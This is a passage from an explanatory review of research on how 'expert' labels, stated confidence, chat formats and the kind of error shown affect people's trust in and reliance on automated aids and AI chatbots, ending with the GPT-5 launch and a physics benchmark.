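The label therefore changed both trust and compliance, and neither effect reversed. All the differences were statistically significant except the one in estimated reliability, which narrowly missed significance. Trust and compliance declined as the experiment went on, but trust ratings for the expert aid did not fall detectably faster than those for the novice aid, contrary to Spain's prediction. In an exploratory test, the label's effect on compliance over time depended on image quality, so compliance may not have declined equally in every condition.

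In the first two rows, the expert's rating appears to fall more steeply, by 1.51 points against 0.80. Spain did not test that comparison, and the number of students differs slightly between the rows. Still, much of the loss plausibly came early. Students had seen dozens of trials by the end of the first stage, so comparing one stage with the next would miss a quick initial disappointment. Even on this reading, the result is assimilation, because the expert's rating fell further but still finished higher.

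Students with the expert aid reported more targets that weren't there and scored no better overall. With the worst images, they reported a target on 64% of the trials where the aid's confidence rating was 50%.

The expert may have kept its advantage here, after losing it at the luggage scanner, because Spain's aid displayed its uncertainty every time. An aid that puts the chance of a target at 25% isn't really wrong when there is no target, even if its makers have called it the best in the world. Students responded strongly to the stated confidence, reporting a target on 36% of trials when it was 25% and on 75% when it was 75%. That difference is much bigger than the six points between the expert and the novice.

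In a smaller experiment with the same kind of task, *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss tested 41 students and found that labeling the aid an expert or a novice affected compliance when the images were poor. On 24 such trials with system confidence at 50%, students with the expert aid reported a target about 16 times and those with the novice aid about 13 times. On clearer images, the label made no detectable difference, though with so few people a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The pattern is plausible, because people who can check an answer themselves have less need to consider its source.

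Spain also describes a warehouse-management simulation by Mayer (2008). People who expected an automated system to perform well depended on it more during the first session than people who expected it to perform badly, but this difference had disappeared by the end. High expectations therefore ended in a disadvantage with the luggage scanner, no difference in the warehouse simulation and a smaller advantage with the target detector. Spain interprets Mayer's result as a breakdown of the perfect automation schema. It could also be explained by people learning how good the system was and no longer caring about the description.

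### One obvious blunder

The schema also predicts that people forgive a person's errors more readily than a machine's. Three online experiments with 823 participants tested this between November 2020 and April 2021. Participants assessed loan applications, looked for suspicious tissue in simulated X-rays or checked containers at a fictional chemical plant. Their adviser was an AI, a conventional decision-support program or an experienced colleague, and they were told that all three had the same reliability, above 90%. Each participant handled ten cases, and half received plainly absurd advice on the seventh, such as a recommendation to grant a full loan to someone with no job and heavy debts.

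People trusted the human colleague most in every task. In the X-ray task, for example, the colleague scored 83 out of 100, the AI 66 and the conventional program 70. The blunder lowered trust in that task, but not detectably more for the machines than for the human. The loan task had the same result, though the drop in trust was small enough to be chance. The schema predicts that people trust machines more than humans at first and less after an error, but here they trusted the machines less from the beginning.

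The researchers removed 77 people who had followed the absurd advice exactly, since they could not tell whether these people had been inattentive or had trusted the adviser too much. This could matter because it takes some of the most trusting participants out of the groups that saw an error.

Participants also no longer preferred the human when they imagined the decision was about them. Their willingness to have such an adviser alone decide their own loan application averaged 3.68 out of 7 for the AI and 2.79 for the human. People who prefer a human colleague may still prefer a machine as a judge, perhaps because they expect it to be less biased.

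Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, studied how people regain trust as well as how they lose it, again with a simulated X-ray task. They presented the adviser as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The adviser was faultless at first, then made errors, then was faultless again. Both reported trust and trust shown in behaviour rose, fell and rose again in all three groups, and forgiveness did not differ between the advisers.

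People trusted the human expert most, followed by the AI and then the human novice. This ranking explains part of the disagreement in the older literature. Researchers will find that people prefer humans if they compare an AI with a human expert, and machines if they compare it with a novice. *Who's the real expert here?* also found a general bias towards the human when people planning a military convoy had one human and one automated adviser, with different levels of presumed expertise.

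*Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, names a new pattern in which trust in an AI falls and recovers after a failure much as trust in a person does, but stays below trust in a human expert throughout. This pattern is good evidence against a special penalty for machines, but weaker evidence about the expert label, because the 2023 experiment varied the expertise of the human and not that of the AI. Failing to find a difference in forgiveness makes a large difference unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

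### Why the studies disagree

One difference between the studies is the number of errors participants saw. In the luggage study, participants with the 70% adviser saw about 60 errors, and at the beginning they followed the expert more than the novice. If the experiment had stopped after ten bags, it might well have shown an advantage for the expert. The loan, X-ray and chemical-plant experiments stopped after ten cases, with one error at most, so they could easily have missed a penalty that appears only after several errors. But the students in Spain's study completed 192 trials without turning against the expert aid, so repeated errors are not enough on their own to produce a reversal.

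The visibility of the error doesn't seem to explain why the studies disagree, because people treated the AI and the human alike even after the absurd loan recommendation, which was about as visible as an error can be. Errors on tasks that people find easy do seem to be especially damaging. The choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement either. Madhavan found a penalty in behaviour but not in stated trust, which may mean that questionnaires miss it, but Rieger and colleagues measured both and found no difference in forgiveness in either.

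The date of the experiments may matter more, because the schema depends on people expecting perfection, and by 2020 the participants in the online experiments didn't. In the X-ray task they estimated their adviser's reliability at 77% on average, although it had been right in at least nine cases out of ten. People who already assume that a machine errs about a quarter of the time won't feel betrayed by one mistake. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller likewise found no algorithm aversion immediately after bad advice when 87 people made a series of forecasts, and their estimates suggested that appreciation of the algorithm grew over time.

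The older view persists in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, which says people commonly assume that machines are perfect until they learn otherwise, and gives as an example the many ChatGPT users who trusted output with invented references. But people often trust an answer because checking it is tedious, which doesn't require believing that the source is infallible. An expert label also didn't make Spain's students expect perfection. They gave even the Super Contrast Detector only 4.82 out of 7 before using it.

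The evidence that an "expert" label raises initial trust is fairly solid. The luggage study found that, after errors, people trusted an expert machine less than a novice one, but Spain's very similar experiment did not reproduce this. The luggage study also found that people punish expert machines more than expert humans for errors. The loan, X-ray and chemical-plant experiments can't overturn that finding because they never compared an expert machine with a novice one, but they do make it look less like a general rule.

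Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, presented 512 people with a failure by an online "AI doctor" and varied what followed. Trust recovered better when the explanation attributed the failure to the system itself rather than to something outside it, when the AI doctor offered emotional support rather than information, and when it seemed more human. The label "doctor" is a strong authority cue, and participants were evidently willing to trust the system again. But the experiment had no human doctor or plain chat assistant for comparison, so it can't show whether the label made forgiveness easier or harder.

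*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports that when a human expert, in this case a technician, failed, ratings of the technician fell on all eight measures the researchers compared, while trust in the AI that the technician worked with did not change detectably. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed significantly. If the pattern holds, though, an AI that reaches the public through a human professional may keep its reputation when the professional makes a mistake.

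## Confident sources and the cost of being caught wrong

Calling a source an expert vouches for everything it says, whereas saying "I'm absolutely sure" vouches for a single claim, which is usually easier to check. Most research on what happens when such assurances turn out to be wrong concerns human witnesses and advisers, and researchers have repeated only part of it with machines.

### The witness who was sure

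Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues ran two mock-jury experiments for *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), both described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness made a mistake, saying the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

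Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made a mistake, but less credible when both made the same mistake. An uncertain prosecution witness who made a mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they believed the uncertain one more. Those mistakes weren't about the accident, so the participants must have been drawing a conclusion about the witnesses themselves. The researchers think they were judging each witness's calibration, or how well the witness's confidence matched their accuracy.

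*Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) gives exact ratings for a later version of the accident story, repeated online with 108 people. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars, but only one witness was confident. Participants then learned that both had picked the wrong man, and later that the real passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver.

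| What participants knew | Confident witness, credibility out of 6 | Hedging witness, credibility out of 6 | Share who believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the testimony | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both picked the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger has an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |

This is contrast in the full sense and, unlike in the travel-bot experiment, a planted mistake is clearly the cause.

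The identical twin gave both witnesses an excuse, and the confident witness recovered most of the lost credibility. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had likewise concluded in 2008 that credibility depends on whether sources had good reason for their beliefs. With another 109 people, Pozzi and Mazzarella tested the opposite case, in which both witnesses picked the right man but camera footage showed that neither could have seen his face. The confident witness's rating fell from 4.79 to 3.43, below the hedging witness's 3.94. People therefore penalise groundless confidence even when it turns out to be right. By the same logic, a chatbot would be easier to excuse for copying a wrong dose from a misprinted textbook than for inventing the textbook.

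### When nobody checks

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when mistakes are harder to discover. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, and better guesses improved their chances of winning a $100 prize. An adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures suggested a ten-pound weight range for each person and stated a confidence level, which averaged 95% for some advisers and 30% for others. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time.

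In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each guess. They rated confident advisers as more credible than less confident ones when the advisers were accurate (4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale), but as less credible when the advisers were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84).

The harsher judgment makes sense statistically. If an adviser's stated confidence is accurate and the guesses are independent, someone who claims 30% confidence will miss five times in a row about one time in six, while someone who claims 95% will do so about once in three million. Five straight misses are therefore weak evidence that the less confident adviser is dishonest or lacks self-knowledge, but they more or less prove that the more confident adviser's percentages are meaningless.

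The penalty appeared only in the ratings. The adviser's accuracy affected how far people moved their own guesses towards the advice, but the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. By contrast, Madhavan's luggage screeners followed the erring expert machine less but still reported more trust in machines than in people.

In the second study, 377 people did a similar task under one of three conditions. Some received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, and they again gave the lowest ratings to the adviser who was confident and wrong. Others received no feedback. They couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, so they rated the confident advisers higher (3.54 against 3.20) and followed them more closely, moving an average of 93% of the way to a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way to a hesitant one's.

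The remaining participants could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. Fewer than half ever did, perhaps sensibly, since a perfect guess earned only two tickets. But 53% of those with a hesitant adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. People also moved their guesses further towards the confident advice. Among those who bought feedback, the adviser's confidence had no effect on how far they followed the advice, but they had chosen to buy it and may have differed from the others in other ways.

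The witness ratings allow a rough estimate of how many readers must check a source's claims before overconfidence hurts its ratings. If a source is always wrong and each reader judges it on one claim, readers who don't check rate it 4.38 when it sounds confident and 3.79 when it hedges. Readers who do check rate it 2.67 and 4.10. The two averages are equal when about 29% of readers check, and below that level the source gets better ratings by sounding confident. At 4%, the share of chatbot news users in the Reuters Institute survey who regularly click through to sources, the confident source would average 4.31 and the hedging one 3.80. Real users return many times and hear about other people's bad experiences, so the true threshold is probably lower than 29%, but it would have to be below 4% for hedging to get better ratings from these users.

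Busy people may not count an error against a source even when they know about it. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times and the other only when right. Adults later preferred the second witness, but children of five and six preferred the one who was always confident. So did adults who had to do another task at the same time, as the original researchers also report in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*. Someone asking a chatbot for help during a working day may be more like the distracted adults than like a juror.

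### Confidence without a claim

Some overconfident people keep their reputations after being caught. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this depends on whether they put their confidence into words. In the study, 444 people chose a partner for a game of reading emotions from faces, and the partner's score would affect their chance of winning $50. Half read statements from two men, one claiming to have done better than the vast majority in a practice round and the other expecting to be below average. The other half watched short videos in which the men talked only about their backgrounds. One man spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke with assurance, while the other hunched forward and spoke timidly.

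In both versions, just over two thirds chose the confident man. Everyone then learned that both men had scored below average. After that, only 40% of those who had read the written claims chose the confident man, compared with 67% of those who had watched the videos. A repeat with 201 people and a different game gave almost the same result. The confident man's appeal in the video fell from 4.12 to 2.82 out of 6, but the timid man's rating also fell and remained lower.

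The researchers' explanation is plausible deniability. A man who shows confidence only through his posture hasn't made a claim that a score can refute, unlike one who says he beat most people. When a later experiment clearly tied a candidate's confident manner to a claim about his performance, the penalty returned.

Many of the authority cues on an AI product resemble a confident posture more than a written claim. An official seal or a name with "science" in it raises expectations without stating anything that one wrong answer would disprove, whereas counting errors can refute a published accuracy of 95%. If the analogy holds, vague framing should survive errors better than specific promises. Spain's target detector fits this prediction, since it kept its advantage under a grand name. So does Yin's experiment, where people largely disregarded a stated accuracy once the model had done badly.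 The luggage scanner fits less well, because it lost its lead despite the fairly vague label "expert". Tenney and colleagues studied only human candidates, so applying their result to a product name is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

### The price of admitting doubt

Hedging protects a source that turns out to be wrong, but it may make people trust the source less from the start. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five studies that tested this by presenting facts and figures with or without a statement of their uncertainty. Overall, stating the uncertainty reduced trust slightly. The loss came mainly from explicit statements in words that a figure was uncertain, while a numerical range did little harm. Readers didn't register words such as "estimated" or "about" as uncertainty at all.

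Other results are less favorable to ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. Average effects can also hide disagreement between people. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

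These studies measured trust in figures that nobody had yet shown to be wrong, so they capture how much trust hedging loses but not how much it preserves once an error is found. In Pozzi and Mazzarella's witness experiment, participants rated the hedging witness about 0.6 points lower than the confident one before the error and about 1.4 points higher after it. However, a source that hedges loses some trust every time and benefits only if someone finds a mistake.

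With language models, hedging can also change what people do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictitious search engine based on a language model. When its answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that readers take impersonal wording to mean that the evidence is unclear, but first-person wording to mean that this particular source may be wrong.

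The gain in accuracy matters more than the loss of confidence, because a hedge is meant to make people rely less on answers that may be wrong. But hedges help only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. A model that adds "I'm not sure" to every answer gives no more guidance than a fixed disclaimer at the bottom of the page.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) tests whether readers can tell which of a model's answers to doubt. Researchers can use the probability a model assigns to each possible answer as a measure of its internal confidence, but readers don't see that probability and have to judge from the explanation. With the models' usual explanations, readers overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.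 When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates came closer to the truth and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The models in that study, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old. Newer models are right more often, which would shrink the overestimate even if readers were just as credulous. But readers wouldn't necessarily get better at spotting the remaining errors, and a fluent error may be harder to notice among many correct answers.

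### Whether a chat format lowers authority

When asked directly, people say they trust encyclopedias more than chat assistants. But *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) found that this preference didn't carry over to how people judged the information itself. This casts doubt on the assumption that a chat assistant has less authority than a reference work and so is forgiven more errors.

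In two experiments, 1,222 people read or heard short answers to general-knowledge questions. The same text appeared as a Wikipedia page, as a screen recording of ChatGPT typing, or as a video of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speaking. Half of the answers contained errors, some of which people could detect without outside knowledge. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it won't notice them.

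Overall, people found information more credible when it came from the two conversational sources than from the encyclopedia. They were also worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when Alexa spoke them than when they read them in the encyclopedia. The evidence is weaker for ChatGPT, because people did significantly worse with it than with the encyclopedia only in the second experiment. That experiment also gave some participants unbranded versions of the sources, which made no detectable difference. The effects came from the format rather than the name, although an unbranded chatbot is still recognisable as a chatbot.

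Anderl and colleagues suggest that conversation triggers habits people learned from talking with other people, including the assumption that a partner is trying to tell the truth. Participants did report a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being when they saw ChatGPT than when they saw the encyclopedia (3.72 against 2.49 out of 7 in the first experiment). But they only watched someone else's conversation. Taking part might make the effect stronger, or it might let people ask about anything that looked odd.

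Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar pattern with medical claims. They showed 405 people in Poland two true claims and two false ones, formatted as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One false claim promoted urine therapy, and the other was that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need medication.

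| Average credibility out of 5 | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format had no detectable effect on belief in the true claims, but people found the false ones more credible in a conversation, whether with a chatbot or on a forum, than in an article. Frequent users of language models were no more sceptical than anyone else. The forum result shows that the effect isn't specific to AI, but the forum post also carried a username that suggested health expertise, so conversation may not be the whole explanation. People still rated the false claims below the midpoint of the scale in every format.

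Both experiments used prepared text instead of a live model, so improvements in accuracy don't make them obsolete, though changes in chatbot design might. Many chatbots now add links and references, which makes their answers look more like encyclopedia entries. Anderl and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT, Wikipedia and a plain text page were equally credible when ChatGPT's conversational character was less noticeable.

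These results complicate the comparison between a chat assistant and a "model for science". If users complain less about the assistant's errors, they may be more forgiving because they were promised less, as the travel-bot experiment suggests, but they may also be missing more of the errors. Presenting a model as scientific might increase complaints for a good reason, if it leads people to read its output as critically as they read an article.

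Conversation can make people less lenient about missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people decided whether to eat at a restaurant after hearing a conversation about it or reading a Yelp listing. When the restaurant's inspection grade was missing, those who had heard the conversation reacted much more negatively and were more likely to mention the omission. A chat assistant may therefore provoke a worse reaction by dodging a question than by answering it wrongly, at least until someone checks the answer.

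## Which mistakes count most against a system billed as an expert

A system's error rate is a poor guide to how the public will react, because some mistakes damage its reputation far more than others. Suppose two science models each get five answers in 100 wrong. One misspells the names of American states, and the other drops a minus sign halfway through a long calculation. Few people would ever find the missing minus sign, but almost anyone can see the misspellings, and many will wonder what else that model gets wrong.

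### What an easy mistake implies

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge a machine's mistakes much as a teacher judges a pupil's. A pupil who can't add 7 and 5 probably can't do algebra, but one who fails at algebra may still be good at arithmetic. They call applying this reasoning to AI "human projection".

Their model has two parts. In the first, people assume that a system has a single level of ability, and that failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak one gets 80% and 20% right. A weak system is twice as likely as a strong one to fail a hard question, so failing one raises the chance that the system is weak from 50% to 67%. But a weak system is 20 times as likely to fail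 an easy question, so failing one easy question instead would raise that chance from 50% to 95%.

This is sound reasoning if the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the machine. The second part of the model describes how far people assume that they are:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who assumes human and machine difficulty are the same.

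To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, a pattern none of the adults showed.

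Another 911 people predicted how likely ChatGPT was to get particular questions right. Their average estimate of 80% was very close to its actual accuracy, but they expected about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. They put the chance at exactly 100% in 43% of their predictions, though hardly anyone did so for every question. This resembles the perfect automation schema, but only for questions that seemed easy.

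People also lowered their expectations more after an easy failure than after a hard one. Expectations of ChatGPT fell by an estimated five percentage points more when it failed a question that 9% of adults get wrong than when it failed one that 77% get wrong. For a human test-taker, the difference was about 11 points, but that estimate is rough because few participants judged a human's failure. Successes had a larger effect, and people were especially impressed when ChatGPT solved a hard problem.

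It is less clear how far such judgments spread from one subject to another. *Human Learning about AI* cites a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues in which people generalised from a model's mathematics to its physics, but not to its literature. On that evidence, a spelling mistake might not make people doubt a model's physics. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

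How an AI is presented can affect how much people project human qualities onto it. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and saw each result. They then chose which to use for easy problems and which for hard ones. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others read about a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box group was also less likely to choose the AI for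 everything, but no more likely to choose the best policy.

Calling a system a "scientific instrument" may therefore have a different effect from calling it an "expert", even though both suggest authority. People would think less of a professor who couldn't spell, but they don't expect an instrument such as a telescope to have that skill. This is only a guess, because neither description in this experiment claimed expertise, and the result concerns overuse rather than harsh judgment.

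### Useless answers, sensible and silly

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so a typical failure is a good answer to a different question. For example, someone who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person might conceivably make the first mistake.

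The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three useful followed by two useless. Half the participants saw the more sensible failures and half saw the sillier ones. Other parents had already rated the two sets as equally useless.

Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger among those who saw the silly failures. At the end, participants could take a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was the choice of 49% of those who had seen sensible failures and 39% of those who had seen silly ones. In the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked it a question. That is only about 15 people and about 6, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

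Everyone saw two failures, so the number of errors can't explain the result. The silly failures also didn't mean that Dewey was generally bad, since Raux said on the podcast *Colloquy* that its answers were helpful 95% of the time. The silly answer may even be safer than a more plausible mistake, because no parent will mistake a discussion of baby food for advice on car seats. But if a chatbot answers a question about one medicine with the dose for a similar one, a parent could easily give that dose.

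### One false alarm in fourteen images

An error's timing and likely consequences also matter. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to work with an AI that checked 14 images, either for military security risks or for social media content harmful to children. For most participants, the AI flagged one harmless image. This false alarm came first, last or at a random point, and an earlier group of raters had judged it severe or mild.

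Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 in the conditions with severe errors and 3.27 in those with mild errors. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

In the follow-up comparisons, the differences were significant only in the military setting. The extra damage from an error that was both severe and late was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08) when the researchers left out participants who had seen no errors. Everyone rated the AI right after the last image, so late errors were still fresh in memory, and their effect might have faded by the next day. The study included only false alarms, so we can't learn from it how people react when an AI misses a real threat.

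Freel and colleagues asked their raters how severe a mistake was, but not how easily a person could have avoided it, and the two may overlap. One participant who distrusted the AI said that its error could have killed people and that a human would not have made it. The second complaint is close to human projection. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) similarly suggests that people may be more forgiving when an AI misses someone in poor light or far away.

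### Blueberries and the state of "Onegon"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" and compared using the model to chatting with a helpful friend who had "PhD-level intelligence". Keegan's *GPT-5* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the model "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". The Journal quotes Altman as saying that GPT-3, an earlier model, had felt like talking to a high school student. By comparing its models to people with different levels of education, OpenAI practically invited the public to project human qualities onto them.

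Users soon found mistakes that a schoolchild could correct. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT-5 and its hyped 'PhD level' intelligence*, a forum post by speak easy (2025), quotes The Guardian's report that the chatbot repeatedly counted three Bs in "blueberry", which has two. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2025) chatted with it on launch day and posted the result beneath a news report of the PhD claim. Another user asked which states have an R in their names and got a list that included Indiana, Illinois and Texas. Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025) recounts that The Register asked for a map of the United States and got one that labelled Oregon "Onegon". Futurism's *Off the Charts* adds "West Wigina" and "Tonnessee" from another user's map. Quartz reports that the model also failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11.

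Miscounting the letters in a word or garbling state names on a map reveals much less about a language model than it would about a person. A model usually processes words in chunks rather than letter by letter, so counting letters can be harder for it than explaining a theorem. Drawing legible labels in a picture is also a different skill from knowing the states' names.

The public ridiculed GPT-5 even though it was probably more accurate than GPT-4o, the default model it had replaced that week. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5's responses with web search on were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. Jeff Dalton of the University of Edinburgh told the Science Media Centre that day-to-day reliability seemed to have improved.

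The public judged GPT-5 quickly. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a test on 20 August of whether the model could reproduce the main theorem of a recent mathematics paper. It was still unclear then whether GPT-5 could contribute to research, a much better test of PhD-level ability than counting letters.

Some of the anger that week had other causes. ChatGPT used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower "reasoning" model. The router broke down for part of the first day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The fault may have caused some of the mistakes people mocked, but the screenshots alone don't show which ones.

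OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Fortune (2025) quotes a user who wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." That person was grieving for a companion, and would presumably have been just as upset if OpenAI had never described its new model as a PhD-level expert.

OpenAI's response dealt mostly with these other grievances. In the 8 August update that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman said the router was working again, let paying subscribers keep GPT-4o and doubled their usage limits. He also promised to show which model was answering and to make the reasoning model easier to select. Fixing the router and making the reasoning model easier to select probably prevented some silly mistakes, but Altman did not withdraw the comparison with a PhD.

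The demand for GPT-4o is another sign that error rates predict public reaction poorly. If OpenAI's figures are right, users were asking for a model about 1.8 times as likely to give a response with a factual error. They either valued its manner more than the difference in accuracy or never noticed it.

Two journalists thought the framing had made the reaction worse. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) argues that the more AI companies promise, the more a modest release disappoints people, which is the contrast explanation. Keegan writes that such mistakes "might be understandable" in a product described as a "technical preview".

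They may be right, but the launch can't settle it, because OpenAI didn't also release the same model as a plain chat assistant. Chatbots were already known for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", so people would probably have tried "blueberry" anyway. Funny failures also spread further on social media than correct answers do. The episode is good evidence of which errors people share when a company claims expertise, but weak evidence of how much the claim added to their scorn.

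It is also an old record of what models can do. In the past year they have gone from struggling with "blueberry" to solving famous open problems in mathematics, but some visible weaknesses remain. In August 2026, Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* discussed a badly mislabelled map of Africa from a presentation. Reuters had used a watermark to trace the map to OpenAI's tools. Some Language Log readers joked about the map, and one complained that nobody had checked it.

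### Errors that only specialists can see

The physics mistakes of today's best models are much harder to laugh at. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and the two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21.

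GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first because several of the experts' solutions used to mark it contained subtle errors. The researchers found these errors when they went back to the experts, who had written the problems. After the experts corrected their solutions, the model's answers matched. Anyone who had published the first score would have blamed the model for the experts' mistakes.

Under such a check, a wrong answer from the model gets a second look if it differs from the expert's, but is marked correct if the expert made the same mistake. The researchers also graded only final answers, ran each agent once in each setting, and chose well-defined calculations. The results therefore don't show that GPT-6 Astra can do a physicist's whole job, which includes deciding which questions are worth asking.

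Whether a reader would notice the other models' errors depends heavily on the reader's expertise. For a problem about a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM took formulas from a published solution to a similar five-dimensional problem and didn't adapt them. Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. This one plausibly would, but to most people the equations would look competent. Opus's mistakes were subtler. In one, it misjudged how quickly an infinite series converges. GLM got a sign wrong early in a set of linked problems, and the error carried through the rest.

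No one has measured how the public would react to these errors. The reaction may be small, since readers in Warren's experiment barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones even in school physics. Specialists can publicise mistakes that others would miss, as scientists did when they tested Meta's Galactica, but they can check only a small share of what a popular system produces.

This gives developers an incentive to fix silly mistakes before technical ones, even if the technical ones could put someone in hospital. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 contain silly mistakes that 95% of readers notice and 200 contain technical mistakes that 1% notice. On average, readers will notice 9.5 of the silly mistakes and 2 of the technical ones. Eliminating the silly mistakes would remove only 5% of all the errors but 83% of those that readers notice. Halving the technical mistakes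 would remove 48% of all the errors but only 9% of the noticed ones. Presenting the system as an expert could make the imbalance worse by attracting more technical questions from people who can't check the answers.

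## Reliance and blame after an authoritative claim

An error usually does harm only if someone acts on it, so a description that persuades people to check less can make the same error rate more dangerous. Suppose two identical programs each give 10,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users catch every error in the answers they check. If one program is sold as an assistant and its users check half of its answers, 50 errors get through. If the other is sold as an expert and its users check only a fifth, 80 get through. The expert's maker would have to cut its errors from 100 to about 62 for it to do no more harm than the assistant.

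When people rely on an AI system presented as an expert without checking its answers, more of its errors end in injury or loss. This gives the public a reason, separate from disappointment, to judge the system more harshly. People may also blame the user who didn't check, the maker who described the product as an expert, or the institution that offered it to the public.

### One car under two names

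Many cars can now steer and control their speed for long stretches while the driver watches the road. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale where a Level 5 car drives itself everywhere. Too much trust in a Level 2 car is dangerous because the driver has to be ready to take over at any moment. Too much trust is also easy to observe, because a camera can record where drivers put their hands and feet.

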